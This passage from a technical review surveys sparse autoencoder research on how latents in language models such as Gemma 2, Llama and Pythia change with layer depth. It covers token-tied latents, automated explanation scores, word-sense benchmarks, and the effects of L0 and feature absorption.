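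The share of latents that are dense, meaning active on more than a tenth of tokens, is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and then rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, 21 dense latents concern first letters. They make up 20 percent of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. Dense latents are therefore less than 1 percent of the autoencoder's latents, but together they supply at least ten of the active latents on an average token.

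Sun and colleagues also compared layers without using their categories, by measuring the angles between the spaces that the densest latents span. Layers 0 to 4 were similar to one another, as were layers 10 to 22, while the last few layers differed from all earlier ones. This supports a division into stages, at least for dense latents in one model. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and mostly examined one width and one sparsity level per layer.

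### Latents that line up with particular tokens

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, cover all of an autoencoder's latents, dense or not, and need no texts to do it. They compare each latent's weights with the vectors that the language model uses for its vocabulary. If e is the latent's encoder row and d its decoder direction, they calculate two scores for every token:

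input scores = W_E e

output scores = W_U N(d)

W_E contains the vector that represents each token at the model's input, and W_U contains the vector that the model uses to score each token as a possible output. N is the normalisation that the model applies just before the output. A token with a high input score should activate the latent, and a token with a high output score should become more likely when the latent is active.

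Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in their vectors, and the scores of its top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them. One such latent promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The word "semantic" is misleading, because the test selects latents tied to particular tokens, which are low in abstraction. A latent that promotes "red", "blue" and "green" could fail because the words are spelled differently, although their shared theme is obvious.

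| Language model | Passing on output scores | Passing on input scores | Pattern for output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | High, then low, then high |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | High, then low, then high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | Near zero, rising to over 50% |

Averaged over layers, about a quarter of Gemma's latents therefore point directly at output tokens. That share depends heavily on the threshold. Liu and Deng used the median value of each criterion at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. With the 25th percentile instead, half of Gemma's latents would pass, and with the 75th, about 10 percent. The pattern across layers depends much less on the threshold. For output scores, the ranking of layers at every threshold in this range had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking at the median.

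Gemma and Llama differ because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Suppose a latent in layer 2 fires on the word "bank", and its encoder row and decoder direction both lie close to Gemma's vector for that word. "Bank" will then have the top output score even if the latent only detects that the current word is "bank". Llama has separate input and output vectors, so a latent that detects a word doesn't automatically get a high output score for it. The share of Llama's latents with passing input scores is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while the share with passing output scores climbs towards the end. The early peak in Gemma's output scores therefore probably reflects mostly input tokens.

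In both models, latents tied to particular tokens are most common in the early and late layers, which fits the hypothesis that abstraction rises and then falls. Their drop in the middle layers is weaker evidence that the latents there are abstract, because a latent can also fail the token test by being polysemantic or by having some other function, such as influencing attention. Liu and Deng estimated how strongly each latent affects what the next layer attends to, and found that the effect peaked in the middle layers. In Gemma, latents that failed the token test were generally more involved in attention than those that passed.

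To check whether the output scores predict real effects, Liu and Deng switched off latents that passed and measured the change in the model's score for each latent's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For latents that failed all three criteria but had decoder directions of similar length and fired at the same position, it was between 0.02 and 0.13. They report the size of the change without its sign, so these figures don't show that each latent made its top token more likely.

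The effect was largest near the output. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) similarly found that removing single-token latents changed the target token's score 13 to 30 times as much in late layers as in early ones. Part of this increase may occur because fewer layers remain to compensate for the missing latent.

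Liu and Deng also asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether each latent's top five tokens shared a meaning, and its answers agreed closely with their classification. But they ran this check only on latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three. Agreement would probably be lower for latents that passed only one or two.

### Explaining a latent from its inputs or its outputs

A latent in a late layer can activate on texts that seem unrelated and still have a simple effect on the model's output. For example, a latent that makes the model more likely to produce "York" would fire on "New", "Duke of", "Archbishop of" and "the Minster in", because "York" is a likely next word after each. An explainer given these texts with the activating tokens marked might list four conditions, or write something vague about titles and places. An explanation of the latent's effect on the output would only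 need to be "say York".

The first-letter latents are examples of this. One at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The tokens it activates on needn't contain an R, because the latent concerns the first letter of the next token. Paulo and colleagues' reputation latent is another example.

Whether a latent is described by the texts that activate it or by its effect therefore affects both how polysemantic it appears and how complex its explanation is. The "York" latent counts as polysemantic when judged by its activating texts, because it responds to several unrelated phrases, and explaining it that way takes four conditions. Judged by its effect, it does one thing and needs only one condition. If late layers have more latents of this kind, explanations written only from activating texts will become longer and less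 accurate with depth, even if the latents are no more complicated than early ones.

This could account for part of the rise in components that Boggust and colleagues found, because their explainer was given only activating texts. A fairer comparison would let the explainer describe a latent by its inputs or its outputs, and keep the shorter description that reaches a set score. Complexity measured this way might fall in the last layers. It might also stay high, because Liu and Deng found clear output tokens in their test for only about half of the latents in Llama's final layer.

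Explaining every latent from its outputs would move the problem from the late layers to the early ones. In Llama's first layers, almost no latents have output scores that concentrate on a group of tokens, so a latent for the word "bank" would look incoherent if explained from its outputs. Liu and Deng report that an earlier method, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, used output scores to enrich explanations but dropped input scores because those performed worse. In Llama, this leaves out the input side, where the early latents are simple.

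The output scores also measure only a latent's direct effect on the prediction. A middle latent may work mainly by changing what later layers do, in which case its highest-scoring tokens may be irrelevant. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a latent has a high input score if it fires on the tokens that its decoder direction promotes, and a high output score if activating it pushes the model's text towards those tokens. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the intended concept. These results cover only residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 models.

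At layer 25, a late layer, Sun and colleagues found latents whose activating tokens form no clear pattern and whose promoted tokens are mostly strings that rarely appeared in training. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident. Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the final normalisation fixed, which suggests that the pair works by rescaling all the token scores together. The pair can be explained briefly, as lowering the model's confidence, but an explainer could not find that explanation by reading activating texts or lists of tokens. Other latents in the same group had a negligible effect on confidence, and their function remains unknown.

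### One autoencoder for every layer

All of these comparisons use a separate autoencoder for each layer, so a difference between layers could come from the autoencoders. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by training a single autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They mainly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 32 active latents per vector.

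Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. But a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, although it was active at many layers over 10 million tokens.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number at which a latent is active, weighted by activation strength. Suppose a latent in a 12-layer model is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. The variance is 0 for each token alone and 9 for the two together. If all the latents' activations were spread evenly over the 12 layers, the overall variance would be 11.9, and this latent's variance would be 76 percent of that.

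In the models tested, a latent's variance across tokens averaged between 54 and 88 percent of the total and generally increased with model size. The variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10 percent of the latent's variance across tokens.

These figures are hard to reconcile with sharply separated stages. If a 12-layer model had three stages of four layers, and each latent were equally active throughout one stage and silent elsewhere, its variance would be 1.25, or about 10 percent of the total. The measured values are several times higher. Stages might still exist as tendencies, with each latent active more often at some depths than others. The same direction could also stand for different things at different depths, which these variances don't measure.

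Part of the result may come from how the autoencoder works. A latent is active only if it is among the 32 strongest on a vector, so it can switch off at the next layer because other latents have become stronger, even though its concept is still present. The reconstructions also lose a fair amount of information, raising the Pythia models' next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57.

Layers may also encode the same content in different formats. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, a learned transformation that converts each layer's vectors to the final layer's format. They expected latents to stay active over more layers. For a single token, activity did become more spread out, but the variance across tokens fell to between 37 and 41 percent of the total. That is still well above the 10 percent that three separate stages would produce.

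### Latents labelled as reasoning

The case for a steady rise in complexity with depth depends on the abstract labels in later layers being correct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests one of the most abstract labels, "reasoning". The researchers ran 64-token pieces of ordinary web text and of texts containing step-by-step solutions through several language models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. These latents count as the model's reasoning latents under the usual method of comparing activations.

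They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations, 45 to 90 percent of the selected latents became significantly more active, including those the researchers classed as only partially or weakly driven by tokens. The remaining latents, which they called context-dependent, varied by layer as follows in the two Gemma 3 models.

| Language model | Reasoning texts | Layer 17 | Layer 22 | Layer 27 |
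|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Maths problems | 21% | 55% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | General questions | 17% | 44% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Maths problems | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | General questions | 21% | 22% | 28% |

Dependence on context peaks at layer 22 in the 12B model but stays nearly flat or rises slightly in the 4B model. The two models have different numbers of layers, so the columns don't correspond to the same relative depths, and the test included no early layers. These results therefore don't establish how abstraction changes with depth.

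A latent that responds to inserted tokens may not track only those tokens. A latent that tracks arguments might also respond somewhat to a stray "therefore", since the word usually signals one. The second test looks for two kinds of counterexample for each context-dependent latent. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern the latent might track and wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning that had activated the latent, keeping the argument but changing the wording.

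A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on the original passages. A paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop early after finding three of each kind. The researchers classified none of the 248 latents tested this way as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or formal openings such as "We are given".

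A search this persistent might also find counterexamples for latents whose concepts nobody disputes, such as those for named people, so the zero would be more informative alongside the result of the same search on those latents. Even so, the paraphrases kept the argument and changed only the wording, so they are strong evidence that "reasoning" is the wrong explanation for the latents that stopped activating. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a milder version of this check in its labelling, and counts a latent as conceptual only if no rule about surface form can explain its activating texts.

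The researchers also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three reasoning latents at layer 22. None improved the model's accuracy on competition maths problems or graduate-level science questions. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but one latent cut accuracy on the science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. The drop doesn't show that the latent represents reasoning, because steering strongly in almost any direction can damage a model's output.

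The study limits its conclusion to single latents that researchers select by comparing activations on two kinds of text. A latent might mix word cues with some aspect of reasoning, or a model might spread reasoning over many latents or represent it in a form that no single direction captures. The 64-token pieces of text would also be too short to reveal a latent that responds to an argument developed over several paragraphs.

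## How explanation scores and sense separation change with depth

Labels alone are weak evidence about how latents change with depth, because a label such as "reasoning" can sound abstract and still be wrong. Several studies have published scores layer by layer. Some scores measure how well latents separate different meanings, and others measure how well an explanation predicts what activates a latent or how the latent affects the model's output.

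### Separating the senses of a word

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a benchmark that tests whether an autoencoder uses different latents for different meanings of one word. It was built from an existing dataset and has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. Half of the pairs use the word in the same sense and half in different senses. For "space", one different-sense pair has a sentence about astronauts in outer space and another about the gap between someone's teeth. A same-sense pair has the sentence about the gap and another about an open space in the jungle.

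For each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues record which latent is most active at the target word. They then calculate:

- **Recall:** the share of same-sense pairs with the same top latent.
- **Specificity:** the share of different-sense pairs with different top latents.
- **Accuracy:** the share of all pairs that come out right. As the two halves are equal in size, this is the average of recall and specificity.

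Specificity is misleading by itself. If an autoencoder with 24,576 latents picked its top latent at random, two picks would coincide only 1 time in 24,576, so specificity would be close to 1, recall close to 0 and accuracy 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues make the same point, but they mistakenly put the chance of a coincidence at about 3 in a billion.

They trained autoencoders on the layers of GPT-2 Small and found that specificity rises from about layer 6. They conclude that the language model works out a word's meaning gradually. This is plausible because attention has to bring in the context first. Haider and colleagues' activation curves for GPT-2 neurons also began to separate at about this depth.

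However, L0 and reconstruction error also rose in the deeper layers. When more latents are active, the top latent may change more often for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose the top latent is the same for 90 percent of same-sense pairs and 60 percent of different-sense pairs at an early layer, and for 70 and 40 percent at a later layer. Specificity rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but recall falls from 0.90 to 0.70, so accuracy stays at 0.65. The top latent is less consistent at the later layer but no better at indicating the sense.

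Something like this may have happened between layers 4 and 6, for which the paper gives exact figures. Recall fell from 0.90 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 6 in the standard autoencoders, and accuracy was lower at layer 6 for four of the five widths.

| Number of latents | Accuracy at layer 4 | Accuracy at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.601 | 0.498 |
| 12,288 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 24,576 | 0.659 | 0.637 |
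| 49,152 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| 98,304 | 0.658 | 0.669 |

Accuracy mostly increases with width, but levels off at about 49,000 latents for layer 4. Within that layer, the attention output had much higher specificity than the MLP output or the residual stream, which Minegishi and colleagues take as a sign that attention helps distinguish senses. The attention output also had a lower F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of same-latent pairs whose senses match). Less consistent latents would also produce high specificity and low F1.

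At layer 4, ReLU had the highest F1, at 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the best JumpReLU autoencoder and 0.66 for the best TopK one. An autoencoder whose top latent never changed would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The best JumpReLU autoencoder had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so its top latent was almost always the same for both sentences, whether or not the word had the same meaning in both. Other latents that respond to the word's meaning may also have been active, but PS-Eval uses only the strongest latent. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

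These autoencoders were also unusual. The ReLU version had 531 active latents per token, about ten times as many as Llama Scope, and by default it was trained on the same kind of sentences that the benchmark uses. Public autoencoders did no better. Accuracy was 0.66 for one trained on GPT-2 Small and 0.52, hardly above chance, for one from Gemma Scope, apparently from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma Scope autoencoder's specificity was only 0.30, although layer 20 is more than three quarters of the way through the model.

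Later layers could separate senses better without having less polysemantic latents. The top latent for "space" in the astronaut sentence might also fire on Korean text, and PS-Eval would still count the pair as a success. A latent that fires on the word "space" in every sense would make the pair a failure, even though it follows a single rule. Early layers may have many such latents because the language model hasn't yet used the context. A rise in specificity would then reflect a change in what the residual stream contains, even if latents were equally monosemantic at both depths. The share of sense-blind latents that Ait Hou and Hwa measured, which also varied by layer in GPT-2 Small, has the same limitation.

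### From a flat curve to a dip in the middle

Paulo and colleagues published the oldest of these layer-by-layer explanation scores, using about 300 explanations per layer for the Gemma Scope autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. The median detection and fuzzing scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. This is evidence against a steady decline with depth, at least for the 32-token excerpts they gave their explainer. L0 varied between 30 and 66 across these layers without a steady trend. This variation could have hidden small differences between layers but is unlikely to have cancelled a large one.

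Their intervention score, which measures how well an explanation describes a latent's effect on the model's output, did rise with depth. An explainer receives the tokens that become more likely when researchers activate the latent, and describes what they have in common. The language model then generates text with and without the intervention. The score is the average increase in the log-probability that a judge model assigns to the explanation when given the altered text instead of the unaltered text. Paulo and colleagues adjust each intervention so that it changes the model's predictions by a set amount, because a very strong one could force the same words every time and be too easy to explain. They attribute the rise to later layers being closer to the output. Random directions remained uninterpretable even in late layers, so closeness to the output isn't enough to make a direction interpretable.

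Later studies test whether an explanation can be used to write new texts that activate the latent. In *SAGE* (2025), Han, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 propose several explanations for a latent, write texts to test them, and then accept, reject or revise each explanation according to how strongly the texts activated the latent. They compared this with Neuronpedia's method, which also used GPT-5 and the same activating texts but wrote one explanation without testing it. They defined generative accuracy as the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the latent to more than half of its maximum activation in its top ten texts.

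| Language model | Method | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Neuronpedia | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAGE | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | Neuronpedia | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | SAGE | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Neuronpedia | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SAGE | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

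Generative accuracy falls with depth in Gemma and Qwen with both Neuronpedia's method and SAGE. In GPT-OSS-20B, it falls from 0.26 to 0.12 between layers 3 and 23 with Neuronpedia's method but rises from 0.59 to 0.67 with SAGE. Both methods were applied to the same latents with the same explaining model, so the direction of the trend in GPT-OSS-20B depends on the method.

Han and colleagues tested only ten latents per layer. If individual latents' accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible when many are near 0 or 1, the standard error on the difference between two layers is about 0.18. Gemma's fall from 0.97 to 0.56 is probably real, but the rise in GPT-OSS could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two methods at layer 23 of GPT-OSS is more convincing because it compares explanations of the same latents.

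The same layer number also corresponds to different relative depths in different models. Layer 23 is the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B but less than two thirds of the way through Qwen3-4B. The Qwen latents come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it is given.

Predictive accuracy changed less. This measure, which is similar to Bills and colleagues' simulation score, is the correlation between the true activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation. With SAGE, it fell from 0.83 to 0.67 in Gemma between layers 3 and 23, from 0.80 to 0.68 in GPT-OSS and from 0.72 to 0.67 in Qwen.

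He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used many more latents, with 300 per layer that the explainer had not seen in training. The explainer is a language model that receives a latent's decoder direction in its residual stream instead of a list of activating texts. They first trained it to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations, then, in two further rounds, to prefer explanations that led to texts that activated the latent more strongly.

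They report generative accuracy and two other scores. The input score is the share of latents for which five texts written to fit the explanation activate the latent more, on average, than five neutral texts. For the output score, a judge sees three sets of texts that the language model produced, one with the explained latent amplified and two with other, random latents amplified, and picks the set that fits the explanation. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

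In Gemma 2 9B, all three scores were highest at 30 percent depth and dipped at 50 percent. The input score then recovered and stayed above 80 percent, while the output score fell to its lowest value at 90 percent depth. He and colleagues infer that latents in the middle layers are inherently harder to describe, and that the effects of late latents on the output become harder to explain.

The dip in the input score may be small. In the paper's main comparison, the score at layer 20, the midpoint, was 77.3 percent, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. At layer 29, a version of the explainer trained on fewer latents averaged 77.5 percent over four runs, so the amount of training data may affect the score about as much as the choice between these two layers. The dip is much larger in Gemma 2 27B, where the input score fell from 82.7 percent at layer 10 to 51.0 percent at layer 22, near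 the midpoint, and the output score fell from 67.7 to 38.3 percent. Scores recovered at layer 34.

### How far the curves agree

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) bases its score on latent activations rather than written explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about the same subject, and the benchmark averages every latent's activation over each story. The score rises when some latent differs sharply between the two stories, and when some latent's response to the subject is far from its average over all subjects. It falls slightly as L0 rises. Middle layers of Gemma 2 2B scored highest.

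| Study | Language model | Autoencoder | Layers sampled | Quantity | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minegishi and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Own, 24,576 latents | All 12 | Specificity for word senses | Rises from about layer 6 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, 131,000 latents | Early to late | Detection and fuzzing | Low at first, then flat |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, 131,000 latents | Early to late | Intervention score | Rises |
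| Han and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 3, 7, 11, 23 | Generative accuracy | Falls |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Transcoder | 3, 7, 11, 23 | Generative accuracy | Falls |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Residual stream | 3, 7, 11, 23 | Generative accuracy | Depends on the method |
| He and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 4, 12, 20, 29, 37 | Input score | Peak at 30%, dip at 50%, recovery |
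| He and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 4, 12, 20, 29, 37 | Output score | Peak at 30%, lowest at 90% |
| He and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma Scope, 131,000 latents | 10, 22, 34 | All three scores | Dip at layer 22 |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | Early to late | Contrast between stories | Highest in the middle |

The middle layers therefore score best on one measure and worst on others. *CE-Bench* averages activations over a whole story, which favours latents that stay active for many tokens, such as the topic latents that Sun and colleagues found in the middle of the same model. A precise latent that fires on one word per story hardly changes the average. The *CE-Bench* score also depends on the most responsive latents, so it could be high even if most of the autoencoder's latents were hard to interpret.

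For Gemma 2 9B, the intervention score rises towards the end of the model while the output score falls, probably because researchers obtain the explanations differently for each score. Paulo and colleagues' explainer describes a latent's effects, whereas He and colleagues reward explanations for activating the latent. The "York" latent from the previous section could get a high intervention score for "say York" and a low output score for "titles and places".

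Mismatches between a latent's inputs and its effects seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) separately explained what activates latents in Gemma 2 2B and how those latents affect the output. The two meanings differed for 70.7 percent of the latents whose explanations were both reliable. In their illustration, a latent fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute". When He and colleagues let their explainer choose from ten candidate explanations instead of two during training, generative accuracy improved but the output score fell.

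Two scores that both concern a latent's inputs can move in opposite directions with depth. For the same latents and explanations in Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEExplainer input score rose from 68.0 percent at layer 15 to 77.7 percent at layer 25, while generative accuracy fell from 58.4 to 52.3 percent. The input score only requires more activation than neutral texts produce, but generative accuracy requires at least half of the recorded maximum. An explanation can therefore pass the easier test if it gets the general subject right but omits what makes the latent activate strongly. A broad explanation can also pass because the neutral texts needn't resemble the activating ones, unlike the similar negatives that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use.

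### Why a score can be low

Explanation scores could fall at some depth because the latents there mix unrelated concepts. They could also fall because each latent represents one concept that is hard to put into words, or because the explainer missed a simple one.

Mixed meanings in a latent can lower its score on one test but not on another. Suppose 60 percent of a latent's activating texts are academic citations and 40 percent are Korean, and the explanation is just "academic citations". In a detection test with 100 activating and 100 random texts, the judge would recognise the 60 citation texts and reject the 100 random ones, for a score of 0.80. Generative accuracy could still be perfect, because every sentence written from the explanation would be a citation. The falls in generative accuracy are therefore weak evidence of increasing polysemanticity, because the measure does not cover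 meanings that the explanation leaves out.

SAGE can detect mixing more directly because it can accept several explanations for one latent. For a latent at layer 3 of Qwen3-4B, the accepted explanations included the word "amnesty" and a group of words such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These may share a pattern of letters, but they have no common meaning. Counting the latents with unrelated explanations at each layer would give better evidence of a trend in polysemanticity than comparing scores, but Han and colleagues report only individual examples.

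Some explanations clearly score low because the explainer made a mistake. At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's method described a latent as responding to negative contractions. SAGE's tests with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and its final explanation was that the latent responds only to "can't". This latent is monosemantic, concrete and easy to describe, despite being in a relatively deep layer.

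In a similar example from He et al., GPT-5 explained a latent at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written from that explanation didn't activate it. SAEExplainer described the latent as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence written from that description activated it at 12.44, more than four times its recorded maximum. Some recorded maxima are therefore far too low, which makes generative accuracy easier to achieve for some latents than others.

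Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, revises an explanation of a latent's effects for up to ten rounds, collecting new evidence when a score is low. On 100 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, it achieved an average output score of 66.7, compared with 27.8 for a method that writes the explanation once. This score measures how much of the latent's effect on token predictions the explanation covers, so it isn't comparable with He and colleagues' score. DAFI's scores were also more consistent across layers, so part of the variation between layers under the simpler method came from the explainer. However, DAFI has an advantage because it revises its explanations using the same score used to evaluate them.

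The large drop in Gemma 2 27B is harder to blame on one explainer. He and colleagues scored five sets of explanations on latents from two layers of each language model. GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's default set, and GPT-5 wrote another. Three of the five sets show the pattern:

| Language model | Layers | Explainer | Input score (%) | Output score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 → 31 | GPT-4o-mini | 62.7 → 70.3 | 62.7 → 57.3 |
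| Gemma 2 9B | 20 → 31 | GPT-5 | 77.0 → 86.3 | 63.3 → 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 → 31 | SAEExplainer | 77.3 → 84.3 | 71.0 → 72.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10 → 22 | GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 → 38.3 | 64.0 → 33.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10 → 22 | GPT-5 | 72.7 → 46.7 | 62.0 → 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10 → 22 | SAEExplainer | 82.7 → 51.0 | 67.7 → 38.3 |

Better explainers raise the input score at every layer, but it still falls with depth. In the 27B model, both scores fall by more than 20 points for every explainer. The explainers could still share a weakness, since SAEExplainer learned from Neuronpedia's explanations and the others rely on short activating texts. An input score below 50 percent also suggests that many of the generated texts didn't activate the latent at all, because a tie at zero counts as a failure. That could happen if the latents at layer 22 respond to something that takes more than a sentence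 to establish.

Earlier results give some support to the idea that middle-layer latents can be hard to describe even when they aren't mixed. Liu and Deng found that latents' influence on attention peaks in the middle layers, and a latent that mainly directs attention may have neither a clear theme in its activating texts nor a clear set of promoted words. Sun and colleagues' topic latents are also hard to explain from separate excerpts, but they make up less than 1 percent of an autoencoder's latents, too few to cause a drop of this size. Neither study covered Gemma 2 27B, so mixed latents remain a possible explanation for the drop at its layer 22.

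## How sparsity, width and training method change the layer trend

If the latents at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B are mixed, the cause may be the autoencoder's training, which can merge concepts that the language model represents separately. Suppose the model represents two concepts, a and b, as perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present in 40 percent of inputs, only a in another 40 percent, and only b in the remaining 20 percent. The autoencoder has two latents, and only one can be active on any input.

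The autoencoder could use one latent for each concept, or one latent for a and a merged latent whose decoder direction lies halfway between a and b.

| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Squared error, separate latents | Squared error, merged latent plus a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Only a | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Only b | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When b appears alone, the merged latent can only reconstruct it as half of a plus half of b. But b appears alone in just a fifth of inputs, so training favours the merged latent.

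If both latents are allowed to be active at once, the separate latents reconstruct every input perfectly. The merged pair still has an average error of 0.1, because it could only produce b alone by subtracting a, and activations can't be negative. Training now favours the separate latents, although the concepts and inputs haven't changed.

The sparsity limit also changes the explanations. An explainer would call the merged latent "b", because it is active whenever b is present. That explanation would predict the latent's activations perfectly but wouldn't show that the latent combines a and b. The latent for a is active only when b is absent, so its explanation needs an extra condition and becomes "a, unless b is also present".

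### When L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this effect in simulations with known concepts. The smallest simulation had five concepts, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so an input contained two on average. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered the directions of all five concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder from the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved its latents away from those directions, and each of the latents for the other four concepts took on some of the first concept. When the first concept instead tended to be absent if the others were present, each of the four latents took on a negative amount of it. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, simply because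 the two rarely appear together.

A larger simulation had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. An L0 of 5 distorted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder that used the correct directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the one with distorted latents. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity trade-off describes this conflict between low reconstruction error and correct latents more generally.

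The L0 used early in training can also affect how mixed the latents are, even when the final L0 is the same. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11, many latents stayed mixed. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 produced the correct latents.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents. These directions should be more alike if many latents contain some of the same concept. In the simulations, the average was lowest at the correct L0.

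In autoencoders for layers 5 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity jumped when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked at around that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

The figure of 200 is approximate. For layer 5, the average similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using this measure to rule out bad values rather than to find the best one. A layer may not have a single best L0, since at layer 12 an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed.

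### Absorption

Sparsity can also distort latents without reducing accuracy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Another is active on "short" and its variants.

The "short" latent keeps the information that "short" starts with S in the reconstruction. Its decoder direction points only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter, but switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

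A simulation by Chanin and colleagues shows why training produces this arrangement. One concept was present in 25 percent of inputs and three others in 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. The researchers then changed the data so that the second concept occurred only together with the first, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". The second concept's latent then added both directions, and the first concept's latent stopped firing whenever the second concept was present. The autoencoder still reconstructed the inputs perfectly, but it needed one active latent instead of two to represent both concepts.

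The saving from absorption comes from the hierarchy between the concepts, so choosing a better L0 doesn't remove absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, across hundreds of combinations of width and sparsity. But L0 does affect the kind of error. First-letter latents in sparser autoencoders tended to miss words that start with their letter, while those in denser ones tended to fire on words that don't. An accurate explanation would have to list the missed words in the first case and the extra words in the second.

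### One L0 for every layer

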